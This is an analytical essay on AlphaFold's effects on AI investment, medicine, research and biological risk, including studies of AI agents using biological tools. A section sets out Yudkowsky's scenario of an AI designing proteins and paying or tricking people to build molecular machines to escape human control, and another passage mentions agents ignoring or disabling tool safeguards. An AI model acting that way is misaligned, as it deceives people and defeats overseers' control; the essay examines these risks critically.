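AlphaFold probably caused only a small part of the spending on general AI. AlphaFold 2 won its contest in 2020, but the investment boom followed the release of ChatGPT two years later. To see what a small part would mean, suppose AlphaFold's prestige raised investment by 1 per cent, and that investment grows by half each year. General AI developers would then reach each level of spending earlier by

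ln(1.01) / ln(1.5) ≈ 0.025 years,

or about nine days. If the increase were 5 per cent, they would be about six weeks ahead. Nobody has measured the true percentage. The effect on capabilities would probably be smaller than the effect on spending, because doubling a budget does not double the rate of discovery.

### How AlphaFold supports the promise of cures

Aguirre quotes DeepMind's mission as "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else." AlphaFold fits this plan as an early example of the second step. In a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika 2026), Hassabis describes AlphaGo and AlphaFold as practical projects that let him test his ideas. When Jumper announced his departure, Hassabis wrote that AlphaFold had shown the field what AI could do for science and medicine.

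Other company leaders make larger claims. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that AI might find out how to cure cancer with ten gigawatts of computing power.

AlphaFold seems to support these promises because it solved a 50-year-old problem in biology, so a more capable AI should be able to solve harder ones. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns on the harms of technology, Javorsky objects that this reasoning credits general AI with the work of specialised systems. Most of the medical progress she describes comes from scientists who train a model on carefully selected data to solve one problem. Companies then present that progress as evidence of what superintelligence will do.

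Structure prediction was also unusually well suited to AI, as the AI news publication Transformer explains. DeepMind had a large archive of clean, standardised data, it knew what form the answer should take, and biologists already had ways to check it. Cancer researchers have no comparable archive. The treatment they need could be anything from a small molecule to a therapy made of living cells, and checking it means treating patients and waiting. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that AI can solve well-defined problems with plentiful data, but weak evidence that it can cure cancer.

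General-purpose AI can easily get credit for results that came from narrower tools, as happened with a cancer vaccine from the drug company Moderna. In August 2026, many technology enthusiasts cited the vaccine as proof that AI now discovers cancer vaccines. Its developers had used machine learning, but the techniques were ordinary, and the first human trial began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

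The promise that general AI will cure cancer may still affect politics, because it makes anyone who delays the technology seem to be letting patients die. Tristan Harris, who conducted the interview with Javorsky, attended a US Senate forum on AI with the heads of the largest technology companies. He recalls that people there who had relatives with cancer found this argument especially hard to resist. This is one campaigner's recollection, and the promise has not stopped some politicians, such as Senator Sanders, from proposing a ban on superintelligence.

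### Amodei's admission

In an August 2026 post, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Amodei conceded that talk of curing cancer had become a cliché and that most people thought it deceptive. Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the large benefits they had promised. He thought that only actually curing cancer would win back trust.

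When Amodei saw a crisis of trust, biologists had been using AlphaFold 2 for five years and two of its creators had a Nobel Prize. This is evidence against the claim that AlphaFold has won broad public support for general AI. His proposed solution, however, supports the idea that a larger medical success could win such support. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic is doing more work in biology and medicine partly to improve its reputation. The company has bought several biotechnology start-ups and begun to look for drugs itself. If one of these projects produced a cure with a narrow model, a company that builds general AI would still get the credit.

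Investors may also be easier to persuade than the public. In a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market launch in November, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be gone in less than a decade. Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* includes replies from the drug industry, among them one from Dave Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, who said this would be amazing but was unlikely, because most of biology is still unmapped and human trials take so long. In Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*, Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals recalls a technology executive claiming that AI would cure 90 per cent of human disease in seven years, and dismisses the idea as "complete BS".

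### The case for tool AI

Aguirre wants governments to encourage tool AI instead of general AI. Tool AI helps people with bounded tasks and doesn't pursue goals on its own. He believes it can transform medicine, speed up science and improve education while people keep control. Developers could combine several tools into a larger system, as long as people still supervised the whole. He also proposes more public and non-profit development, so that a few companies have less control over what gets built.

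Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, similarly argued in 2024 that controllable tools can provide almost everything that people are excited about in AI. He gave AlphaFold as an example. He wanted governments to set binding safety standards for AI, as they do for medicines. Companies could then sell tools they had shown to be safe, but could not build a general system without first showing how to control it.

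Aguirre would use liability rules and limits on computing power to drive general AI out of the market. Neither proposal relies on tools to do this. The tools matter because they reduce what society gives up by accepting those limits. How much they reduce it depends on how many of the promised benefits they can provide.

### What stands between AI and a cure

Javorsky supports tool AI in medicine, but she thinks a lack of intelligence is rarely the main obstacle to a cure. For any unsolved medical problem, she would first ask whether more intelligence would solve it. If it would, she would ask whether existing AI is already good enough. If it wouldn't, she would ask what else is in the way.

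Existing AI does well where researchers have measured something thoroughly. It can find breast cancer in mammograms because experts have labelled many images. It can predict whether a new compound will be toxic by comparing it with large libraries of compounds with known effects. It can also help surgeons judge during operations whether they have removed a whole tumour.

Biology as a whole has no complete set of rules from which a computer could work out the rest, so scientists have to measure what they want to know. Many existing measurements are poor. American hospitals designed their electronic records largely for billing, and up to 70 per cent of biomedical findings don't hold up when other scientists repeat the work. Some measurements also take years to collect, such as whether a treatment keeps patients free of cancer for five years.

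Rules and incentives can also block a good drug. Javorsky gives the example of a drug that adds ten months of life for 30 per cent of patients and nothing for the others. The average gain is only three months, so the drug may fail a trial that measures the average. Halicin, an antibiotic that researchers discovered with AI and validated in 2020, is still unavailable because antibiotics make little money.

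Besides better models, her remedies therefore include a national collection of cancer data, trials that select patients by the biology of their tumours, and payments to drug companies that depend on whether patients recover. The claim that narrow tools would suffice assumes that these institutions are reformed too.

Some of her evidence is weaker than her conclusion. She writes that medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days by some estimates, while cancer deaths and drug approvals have barely changed. The 73-day figure began as a 2011 projection, and having more papers is not the same as understanding more. The age-adjusted American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, and US regulators approve roughly twice as many new drugs a year as in the 2000s. An AI that could tell which of the unreliable findings were true would give scientists something they lack.

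Amodei wants regulators to approve promising drugs faster because AI will make good candidates more common. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, replies that a drug's better chance of success does not shorten the trial needed to prove it works. An early biological sign that reliably predicted survival would shorten the trial, and AI could help to find one. But confirming that the sign works would still require data from trials run at today's speed.

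### What AlphaFold has changed in research

Two large studies have measured AlphaFold 2's effects on science. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), working for the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies how to make research more productive, traced the chain of citations to three central AlphaFold papers within a collection of about 5 million articles, patents and protein structures. They compared this work with ordinary structural biology and research based on other leading advances in the field. To study individual researchers, they matched people who had similar records before taking up the new methods.

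Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimentally measured protein structures than the baseline, a larger increase than for the other advances. AlphaFold has therefore not made laboratory measurement unnecessary. These researchers' other results were mixed.

| Outcome | Papers | Researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of publications | not applicable | 2.5% more | 5.1% more (weak evidence) |
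| Citations by other papers | 28.9% more | 8% more | 10.4% more |
| Disease-related work | no clear difference | 9.3% more likely | 5.0% more likely |
| Citations by clinical articles | about twice as likely | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The last row covers clinical articles, which report trials or other studies that involve people or samples from them. These articles were about twice as likely to cite a paper linked to AlphaFold 2 as an ordinary one. But researchers and laboratories that took up AlphaFold 2 saw no significant increase in clinical citations. Scientists may use AlphaFold more often on topics that already interest doctors. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson suggest instead that clinical articles may be too rare for an effect to show up. Of the nearly 41,000 papers they had found by March 2025 that cited AlphaFold 2 directly, only 267 were clinical articles.

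The study cannot establish that AlphaFold caused any of these differences, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner. Researchers can also cite AlphaFold without using it, and even a real increase in clinical citations would not show that patients lived longer.

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) examines whether AlphaFold 2 changed which proteins scientists study. The study sorted 245,396 experimental structures into groups of proteins with similar sequences. A structure counted as novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold 2's release, the novel share was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. Afterwards it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. Most of that gap comes from the end of the decline, which would have lowered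 the share by 4.2 points over three and a half years.

The timing alone could be a coincidence, because laboratories were also reopening after the COVID-19 pandemic. But the change was concentrated among proteins for which AlphaFold gives confident predictions, and was largely absent among the others. Papers that cited AlphaFold covered 38.3 per cent more novel proteins than those that did not. Among papers that use protein structures, the share dealing with genes that had no measured structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend by 2025. Other protein models appeared in the same years, so AlphaFold may not be the only cause.

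Sun and colleagues explain the shift with a simple model. A scientist chooses the project with the highest value of

chance of success × value of success − cost.

Suppose a scientist is choosing between a familiar protein, with a 60 per cent chance of a result worth 10, and a novel one, with a 10 per cent chance of a result worth 40. Each project costs 2. The familiar protein is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 and the novel one 0.1 × 40 − 2 = 2, so the scientist chooses the familiar one. If AI raises the chances to 66 and 20 per cent, the values become 4.6 and 6, and the scientist switches. Whether AI broadens or narrows research therefore depends on whether it helps more with unfamiliar or familiar problems.

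More attention to neglected proteins could lead to new treatments, but the study did not measure any. No drug its makers described as AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026, according to Transformer. AlphaFold's effect on drug discovery remains unproven, and Jumper expects later models to play a more direct part, according to Hindustan Times' *Nobel-winning AI scientist John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind*.

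The lack of an approved drug is weak evidence against AlphaFold because so little time has passed. Kalinic quotes a figure from social media that the 20 most recently approved drugs took an average of 14 years to go from the first human test to US approval. At that pace, a drug designed with AlphaFold's help that entered human trials in 2023 would be approved around 2037. Approval times that long would also make Amodei's ten-year forecast very hard to meet, whatever kind of AI designs the drugs.

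### Specialised systems against general agents

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, expects general-purpose agents to matter far more for health than AlphaFold. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In the discussion below his essay, Guy Raveh suggested speeding up beneficial tools like AlphaFold while slowing down language models. Barnett replied that medical progress depends on much more than medical research. He argued that more research money in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depend on industries that did not yet exist, such as liquid helium production. He thinks better medical AI alone would likewise not cure cancer, but agents that can replace workers across the economy could help build everything else a cure requires.

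Javorsky and Barnett agree that clever medical software will not be enough. Javorsky expects people to provide the rest through reform and better data, while Barnett expects general AI to do so. A general agent could do much of the work that slows medicine down, such as organising trials, writing applications to regulators and designing factories, but it would still have to wait for tumours to grow. It would also need machines to do the laboratory work, and Jacob Kimmel, who runs the biotechnology company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biology experiments.

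Barnett also argues that general agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger without losing the benefit. This is partly right, since an agent that can run a drug company by itself could also pursue a harmful aim by itself. But some dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people or resisting shutdown, contribute nothing to medicine. A system that proposes experiments for people to approve would be somewhat slower but keep much of the benefit.

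Direct comparisons of general and specialised models give each side some support. In March 2025 Google released TxGemma, a general language model further trained on data about drugs, proteins and diseases. Its developers compared it with the best specialised model on each of 66 drug-development tasks, such as predicting toxicity. It matched or beat the specialist on 50 tasks, including 26 where it was better. Further training can turn a general model into a strong biological one, but specialists kept their lead on about a quarter of the tasks. None of the tasks involved predicting a protein's atomic coordinates, which is AlphaFold's strength.

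General models have improved greatly since then, but drug companies still criticise them. In *F Cancer*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes Ricks as saying that AI models are weak on biology and chemistry questions. Specialised companies have disappointed too. Leiden says that Vertex tested about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none produced a working drug on its own. That result counts against the claim that narrow tools suffice as much as against the promises about general AI.

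Scientists don't have to choose between general and specialised AI, because a general agent can call a specialised model. The two are then complements, so an improvement in one makes the other more valuable. For example, an agent that plans drug experiments is worth more to a company if it can use an accurate protein model to discard bad ideas. In this case a better AlphaFold raises the demand for general AI, contrary to the replacement argument.

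### Whether better medicine would reduce demand

Companies want general AI mainly for reasons other than medicine. Aguirre says they hope to capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output by automating labour. Health care accounts for about a tenth of that output, so even if specialised systems met every medical need, roughly $90 trillion would remain for general AI to automate. Much of health care is also labour that a protein model cannot do, such as nursing and administration.

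After AlphaFold succeeded, Google DeepMind moved several of its researchers from that project to general models. One company's decision isn't conclusive, but there is no sign that AlphaFold's success made the company less interested in general AI.

Aguirre thinks governments also have a military motive, because they privately see general AI as a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons and each fears that a rival will build it first. Curing cancer with narrow AI would not reduce that fear. Tegmark argues that a general AI nobody can control would threaten the government that built it as much as its rivals, so each country has reason to restrain its own companies. If he is right, states could lose interest in general AI because it is dangerous, rather than because narrow tools had satisfied them.

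Narrow successes could have more influence on voters, who are not trying to automate the economy and may want cures more than general AI. Barnett's reasoning shows how much cures could matter. He would accept a one-year delay to AI if it cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by only one point, because so many people would die waiting for AI's medical benefits.

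About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay could cost at most around 600 million lives, even if general AI would have ended all death from the first day. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, each point of extinction risk is worth 80 million lives. Now suppose that narrow tools would save a fraction s of those 600 million during the delay. The delay saves lives overall if

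80 million × (points of risk removed) > 600 million × (1 − s).

If the delay removes one percentage point of risk, s would have to exceed 87 per cent, which is implausible for narrow tools. If it removes five points, s need only exceed one third. These thresholds would be lower in practice because general AI would not end all death at once. Barnett doubts that delay would reduce the risk by much, and in that case even excellent narrow tools would hardly change his conclusion.

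Some people who could benefit from a cure would accept a delay. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. She has written that she would wait longer for a cure, even if she lost her fertility as a result, if that let society approach AI more carefully.

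## Harm done with specialised systems, alone or by general AI

A specialised system can add to the risk of catastrophe without making general AI stronger or making it arrive sooner. People might misuse the system directly, without a general-purpose AI, and that harm counts separately from general AI risk. A general-purpose AI might also use the system to do something it could not do alone. Most of the concern is about biology, because a disease that spreads from person to person can do harm far beyond where it starts.

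### What the tools could offer a malicious user

Biological AI tools differ in how much they could help someone do harm. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from a sequence the user already has. The shape may help a scientist work out what the protein does, but it does not show how to make the protein or whether it is dangerous.

Protein design tools propose sequences that might have a property the user asks for, such as sticking to a target on a cancer cell. A malicious user could ask for a harmful property instead. Other models predict the effects of mutations, which helps doctors interpret a patient's genes but could also suggest how a virus might escape the immune system. Genome models such as Evo 2 have the broadest scope, because a genome holds the instructions for a whole organism. For safety, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals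 and plants from its training data.

Protein designers use structure predictors to check that proposed proteins would fold as intended, so a better predictor makes design tools more useful to everyone who has them.

The usual worry about chatbots is that they could give unskilled people abilities that experts already have. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024), the research centre GovAI says that some biological tools could instead extend what experts can do and make deadlier attacks possible. GovAI also doubts that training compute is a good guide to which tools are dangerous.

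### Google DeepMind's review of AlphaFold 3

When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it also published *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, by Griffin, Howard and colleagues. Biosecurity means protection against serious biological dangers, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Griffin and colleagues report that the company consulted more than 50 experts, in fields from virology to national security, during AlphaFold's development. Staff assessed the likely benefits and harms, and compared AlphaFold 3 with what anyone could already get, including other AI tools and the Protein Data Bank, which has long held measured structures of viral proteins. An internal council reviewed their work.

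They concluded that the company could release AlphaFold 3 safely because it would not materially raise the risk compared with other available structure predictors. They stressed that AlphaFold cannot design proteins, but acknowledged that its success helped design models advance. They also knew of no credible report of anyone using, or trying to use, a biological design model to cause harm.

The conclusion is plausible but limited. The company was judging its own product, and it compared AlphaFold 3 with rival tools, some of which had copied AlphaFold 2. Comparing a new tool with the existing ones is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can miss the effect of a whole field. Suppose ten tools appear in turn, and each raises the risk by 5 per cent over the one before. Every developer could truthfully report a small increase, yet the risk would end up

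1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times as high as at the start.

The review also concerned a service that ran on Google's computers, where the company could screen what people asked for. Griffin and colleagues planned to test this screening at the launch, mainly to prepare for more powerful models. In November 2024 Google released AlphaFold 3's code and let academic researchers apply for a copy of the trained model to run on their own machines, where the company cannot screen what they do with it.

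### How good the evidence is

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published research on two ways AI might help an attacker, by supplying information through a language model or by helping to design something harmful with a biological tool. They found the research limited. Four studies examined the information supplied by language models, and three of these compared a model with ordinary internet access. None of the three established a statistically significant advantage for the model.

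The review found no known case of misuse of biological tools. These tools often fail at the tasks they were built for, and good biological data are scarce and expensive, so the review expects progress to be slow and uneven. It calls biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but adds that dismissing the possibility would be irresponsible.

Part of this case was already out of date when the review was published. The review repeats a criticism that AlphaFold cannot take account of ions, drug-like molecules or other proteins, but AlphaFold 3 had been predicting how proteins combine with these for a year. Progress since then has not been slow either, as AlphaFold 3's successor, IsoDDE, was far more accurate on hard cases less than two years after AlphaFold 3. Four of the review's 13 authors also worked for Cohere or Mistral, companies that build language models and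 have an interest in the answer.

The point about design has held up better. The US National Academies similarly found in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that biological models were still limited in predicting how a pathogen causes disease. A drug may only have to bind to one protein, but a virus has to do many things at once to spread and cause illness. Success at designing single proteins is therefore weak evidence that anyone could design a pandemic virus.

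The research institute RAND instead rates tools by what they could contribute to misuse. In 2025, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of them Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning that they need a closer look. The other 29 caused less concern. These findings do not contradict the review by Peppin and colleagues, who asked whether anyone had demonstrated the danger, because a tool can be rated Red for what experts could do with it even if nobody has ever misused it.

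RAND based its ratings on published descriptions, not new experiments. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a 2026 forum post, argues that basic measurements of what these models can do are still missing, even though tests of general-purpose AI in biology have multiplied.

### Few tools have safeguards

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that only 3.2 per cent of the models in its database have any documented safeguards, and 2.5 per cent have a documented risk assessment. The database also includes leading language models, 95 per cent of which have safeguards, and they account for over half of the models with safeguards. Among the biological models that are not language models, 1.4 per cent have safeguards.

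These percentages overstate the gap, because many of the more than a thousand models in the database probably need no protection, as they could not do much harm. The share of dangerous tools that have safeguards is a more useful figure. Eight of the 13 tools rated Red are fully open source, so anyone can download and change them, and their developers cannot screen requests or cut off a suspicious user.

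As a compromise, some developers offer services that let many people use a model without giving them the trained model itself, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). A plan RAND published in August 2026 would go further. As Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes, it would protect some of the same tools and datasets that are driving medical progress, so the restrictions could also slow useful research.

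### Whether laboratory work is the bottleneck

An attacker with a harmful design would still have to get materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, test the result and release it. Peppin and colleagues think most of the difficulty lies in these stages. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and cannot easily get it from written instructions. Their review cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

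This is a good reason to think that most attacks would fail, but it does not by itself show that AI leaves the danger unchanged. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting the design right and, independently, a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in the laboratory. The chance of doing both is

0.20 × 0.01 = 0.2 per cent.

If a design tool raises the first figure to 80 per cent, the total rises to 0.8 per cent. The attack is then four times as likely to succeed, even though the laboratory work is no easier.

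The bottleneck argument therefore holds only if people who can do the laboratory work can mostly manage the design without AI. That assumption is reasonable, since most of them are trained biologists. If their chance of getting the design right is already 95 per cent, even a perfect design tool would make them only about 5 per cent more likely to succeed overall.

The assumption is weaker for attacks that no expert could design today. If a tool let even a few of those 30,000 people do much more damage, the danger would grow without anyone else gaining the skills. Automation could also ease the bottleneck, because some laboratories already let customers run experiments remotely. Peppin and colleagues found no experimental research on that possibility. The biotechnology executive Jacob Kimmel has said that robots still struggle with biology experiments, which suggests that automation will take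 time.

Laboratory work is still difficult, so biological tools alone probably haven't raised the chance of catastrophe much. This applies especially to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures but doesn't design proteins.

### General agents that can operate the tools

Biological tools are also hard to use. Users often have to choose among many tools, type commands, format the input, write short programs and interpret technical results. A general-purpose agent can now help with all of this. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes two resulting dangers. Agents may lower the barriers for people without expertise, and they may raise the maximum harm that experts can do. An agent can lower the barriers just by operating existing tools, without contributing any new biology.

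A general agent and a specialised biological tool can be dangerous together even if each seems safe alone. Separate tests might correctly show that the agent designs proteins badly and that novices cannot use a protein model, but a novice with both systems could still get a good design. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants developers to test agents and biological tools together.

For RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language-model agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* The agents could make a start at choosing and operating biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. Making a start is much less than producing a working design, and the researchers recommend testing the agents' design abilities next.

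*How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, by SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, compares AI agents with PhD biologists who have programming experience. It tested only work done on a computer. The best models consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical tasks, but had more mixed results on tasks that required biological creativity. They could not carry out the whole process from beginning to end.

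Controlling specialised tools may not be enough to control the agents that use them. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable safeguards built into a tool. It also warns that agents may learn to use published papers and open software to reproduce some of what a restricted tool does. If they do, keeping dangerous tools private will give less protection. Existing specialised tools would also matter less to the total risk, because agents could build their own.

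The brief focuses mainly on tools for designing or modifying biological material, and less on tools that only analyse it. An AI agent could usefully check a protein's likely shape with AlphaFold, but it would need other tools to decide what to make.

### The trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the production of a virus. They received no instructions on how to do the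 tasks.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made the novices perform worse, but there is no sign of a large benefit either.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and tended to complete more of the steps in each task. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a moderate handicap, to 2.62, a substantial benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful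 resource, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment teaches more than reading an explanation.

The trial was too small to settle the matter. The researchers had assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish the central tasks, but so few people in either group did that the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, nonetheless calls it one of the two most rigorous attempts so far to replace theory with evidence.

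Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial used models from mid-2025, which today's models far surpass, and tested them mainly as advisers. It did not test an agent that operates biological tools or laboratory equipment, so it provides little evidence about the combination that now worries the Frontier Model Forum. The trial does support the claim that scores on written tests overstate how much a model can help a beginner in the laboratory.

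### What risk assessments of newer models say

Scores on those written tests have kept rising. SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, with biological filters off, and found that the model beat every human expert score on tests of biological knowledge. The model also did well on practical tasks for agents, but those results were less conclusive. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

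Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical risk, a lower one for known kinds of weapons and a higher one for new kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that tests for such thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

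The risk may also rise gradually rather than jump at a threshold. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that a gradual rise is more likely, because users must still find materials and equipment and work within the limits of a laboratory. The novice trial fits this view, since AI helped people progress through many intermediate steps without visibly changing how many finished.

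### Yudkowsky's protein argument

So far the harm has come from people using AI, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, worried long before AlphaFold that an AI might use proteins for its own purposes. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered how an AI that existed only as software could gain power over the physical world. It might work out how to design proteins that do particular jobs, order them from commercial laboratories, and pay somebody to combine them or trick them into doing it. The proteins would form a simple molecular machine, which would build better machines until the AI no longer needed people. Yudkowsky imagined that this could take about a week after the AI solved protein folding.

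Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) repeats the scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it might well find a better plan. Yudkowsky also says that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and that few have asked since AlphaFold 2.

Yudkowsky was right about that objection, because AlphaFold 2 is a small network far short of superintelligence. But in the scenario, the AI would also have to design new proteins that move and work together as a machine, and AlphaFold predicts only static shapes. Researchers can now design proteins that bind to a chosen target, which is a step in that direction, but a machine that builds other machines would be vastly more complicated.

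AlphaFold's history is also some evidence against the scenario. The system learned from an archive of measured structures, not from the laws of physics, and no comparable archive exists for artificial molecular machines. An AI trying to build them might have to run many experiments, which would take time and could attract attention.

Yudkowsky would expect a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do. He relies on calculations in *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, for the claim that such machines are possible. Even if a machine is possible, designing it correctly might still require testing many failures first. The disagreement is mainly about how much a very intelligent system could learn by thinking alone, and AlphaFold cannot settle it because it learned from measurements.

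### Whether AlphaFold lowers the level of AI at which danger begins

Yudkowsky uses AlphaFold as evidence about what is possible. Someone who had thought no computer could predict how proteins fold should take the scenario more seriously after AlphaFold 2. But proteins were just as predictable before anyone built AlphaFold, so this change of mind does not mean that AlphaFold made the world more dangerous.

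AlphaFold's existence would make almost no difference to a superintelligence, beyond perhaps saving it a few weeks. The training data are public and the computing needed is modest, so a system able to outwit humanity could surely build its own structure predictor.

A less capable AI might benefit more, because it could use a specialised tool for work it could not do itself. Suppose a dangerous plan requires several abilities, and each becomes possible once general AI reaches a certain level. The danger begins when the AI can manage the hardest of them, so

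danger level = the highest level that any necessary ability requires.

The table shows two imaginary cases, with invented numbers on a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index. In both, a set of protein tools makes protein design much easier.

| Ability | Case A, no tools | Case A, with tools | Case B, no tools | Case B, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the proteins | 220 | 150 | 240 | 150 |
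| Deceiving people | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Making the experiments work | 240 | 240 | 210 | 210 |
| Danger level | 240 | 240 | 240 | 210 |

In case A, the tools change nothing because laboratory work was always the hardest part. In case B, they lower the capability score at which general AI becomes dangerous by 30 points. If the best models gained 14 points a year, the danger would begin about two years sooner. However, the weaker AI would be more likely to make a mistake that people noticed in time.

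Laboratory evidence suggests that the world is closer to case A, at least for current systems. Language models already outscore experts on written biology tests, but novices who used them still mostly failed at laboratory tasks. This could change if laboratories become highly automated, because protein design might then be the hardest remaining part.

Even in case B, AlphaFold would account for only part of the change, because the AI would need design tools as well as a structure predictor. Academic researchers also released a close rival, RoseTTAFold, in 2021, although they had drawn on what DeepMind had disclosed about AlphaFold 2. If somebody would have matched AlphaFold 2 by 2025 anyway, its invention in 2020 lowers the danger level only for an AI that existed before 2025, and no AI of that period could have carried out such a plan. AlphaFold's remaining effect is any head start it gave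 later design tools.

### Present-day AI as an indirect cause

Narrow AI can also contribute to a catastrophe without anyone using it as a weapon. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or permanent collapse. A risk factor makes such a disaster more likely or leaves people less able to respond to it. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not itself end civilisation but could lead countries to build and use weapons that would.

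Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI is a risk factor because it changes who has power and what people believe. If governments see AI as a race, they may cooperate less, neglect safety and spend more on autonomous weapons. Technology companies can become hard for states to regulate. In 2021, for example, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets during a dispute over a law that would have made it pay for news. Face recognition gives governments more power over their citizens. Disinformation and polarisation, which they list among the harms of large online platforms, can make it harder for a society to agree that it is in danger.

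None of these effects requires general AI, but some would make it more dangerous. A government that believes it is losing a race has less reason to wait for safety tests, and a divided public will find it harder to demand them.

The paper presents this as a hypothesis and does not estimate the size of any effect. It also leaves out most of AI's benefits, so it cannot show whether narrow AI raises or lowers existential risk overall. Its argument is strongest for systems that watch people or choose what they read. AlphaFold does neither, and its freely available predictions give no country an obvious advantage.

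The prestige of a scientific or sporting success could still encourage an AI race. In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, China published a national plan to lead the world in AI, and observers have often connected the two events. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because a plan of that size probably took much longer than two months to prepare. But if AlphaGo did make governments more competitive, it may have added more to general AI risk than any protein model has so far, even though it could only play Go.

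## Protective uses and differential technology development

The biological tools that might help an attacker also help people develop vaccines, treat patients and watch for dangerous DNA. Speeding up these protective uses is a form of differential technology development. The idea is that changing the order in which technologies arrive can make the world safer, even if people cannot prevent any of them for good.

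### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He doubted that governments could stop any technology with large commercial potential, because some country would break a ban, but he thought they could influence how fast each technology developed and sometimes which came first. In biotechnology, he wanted governments to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

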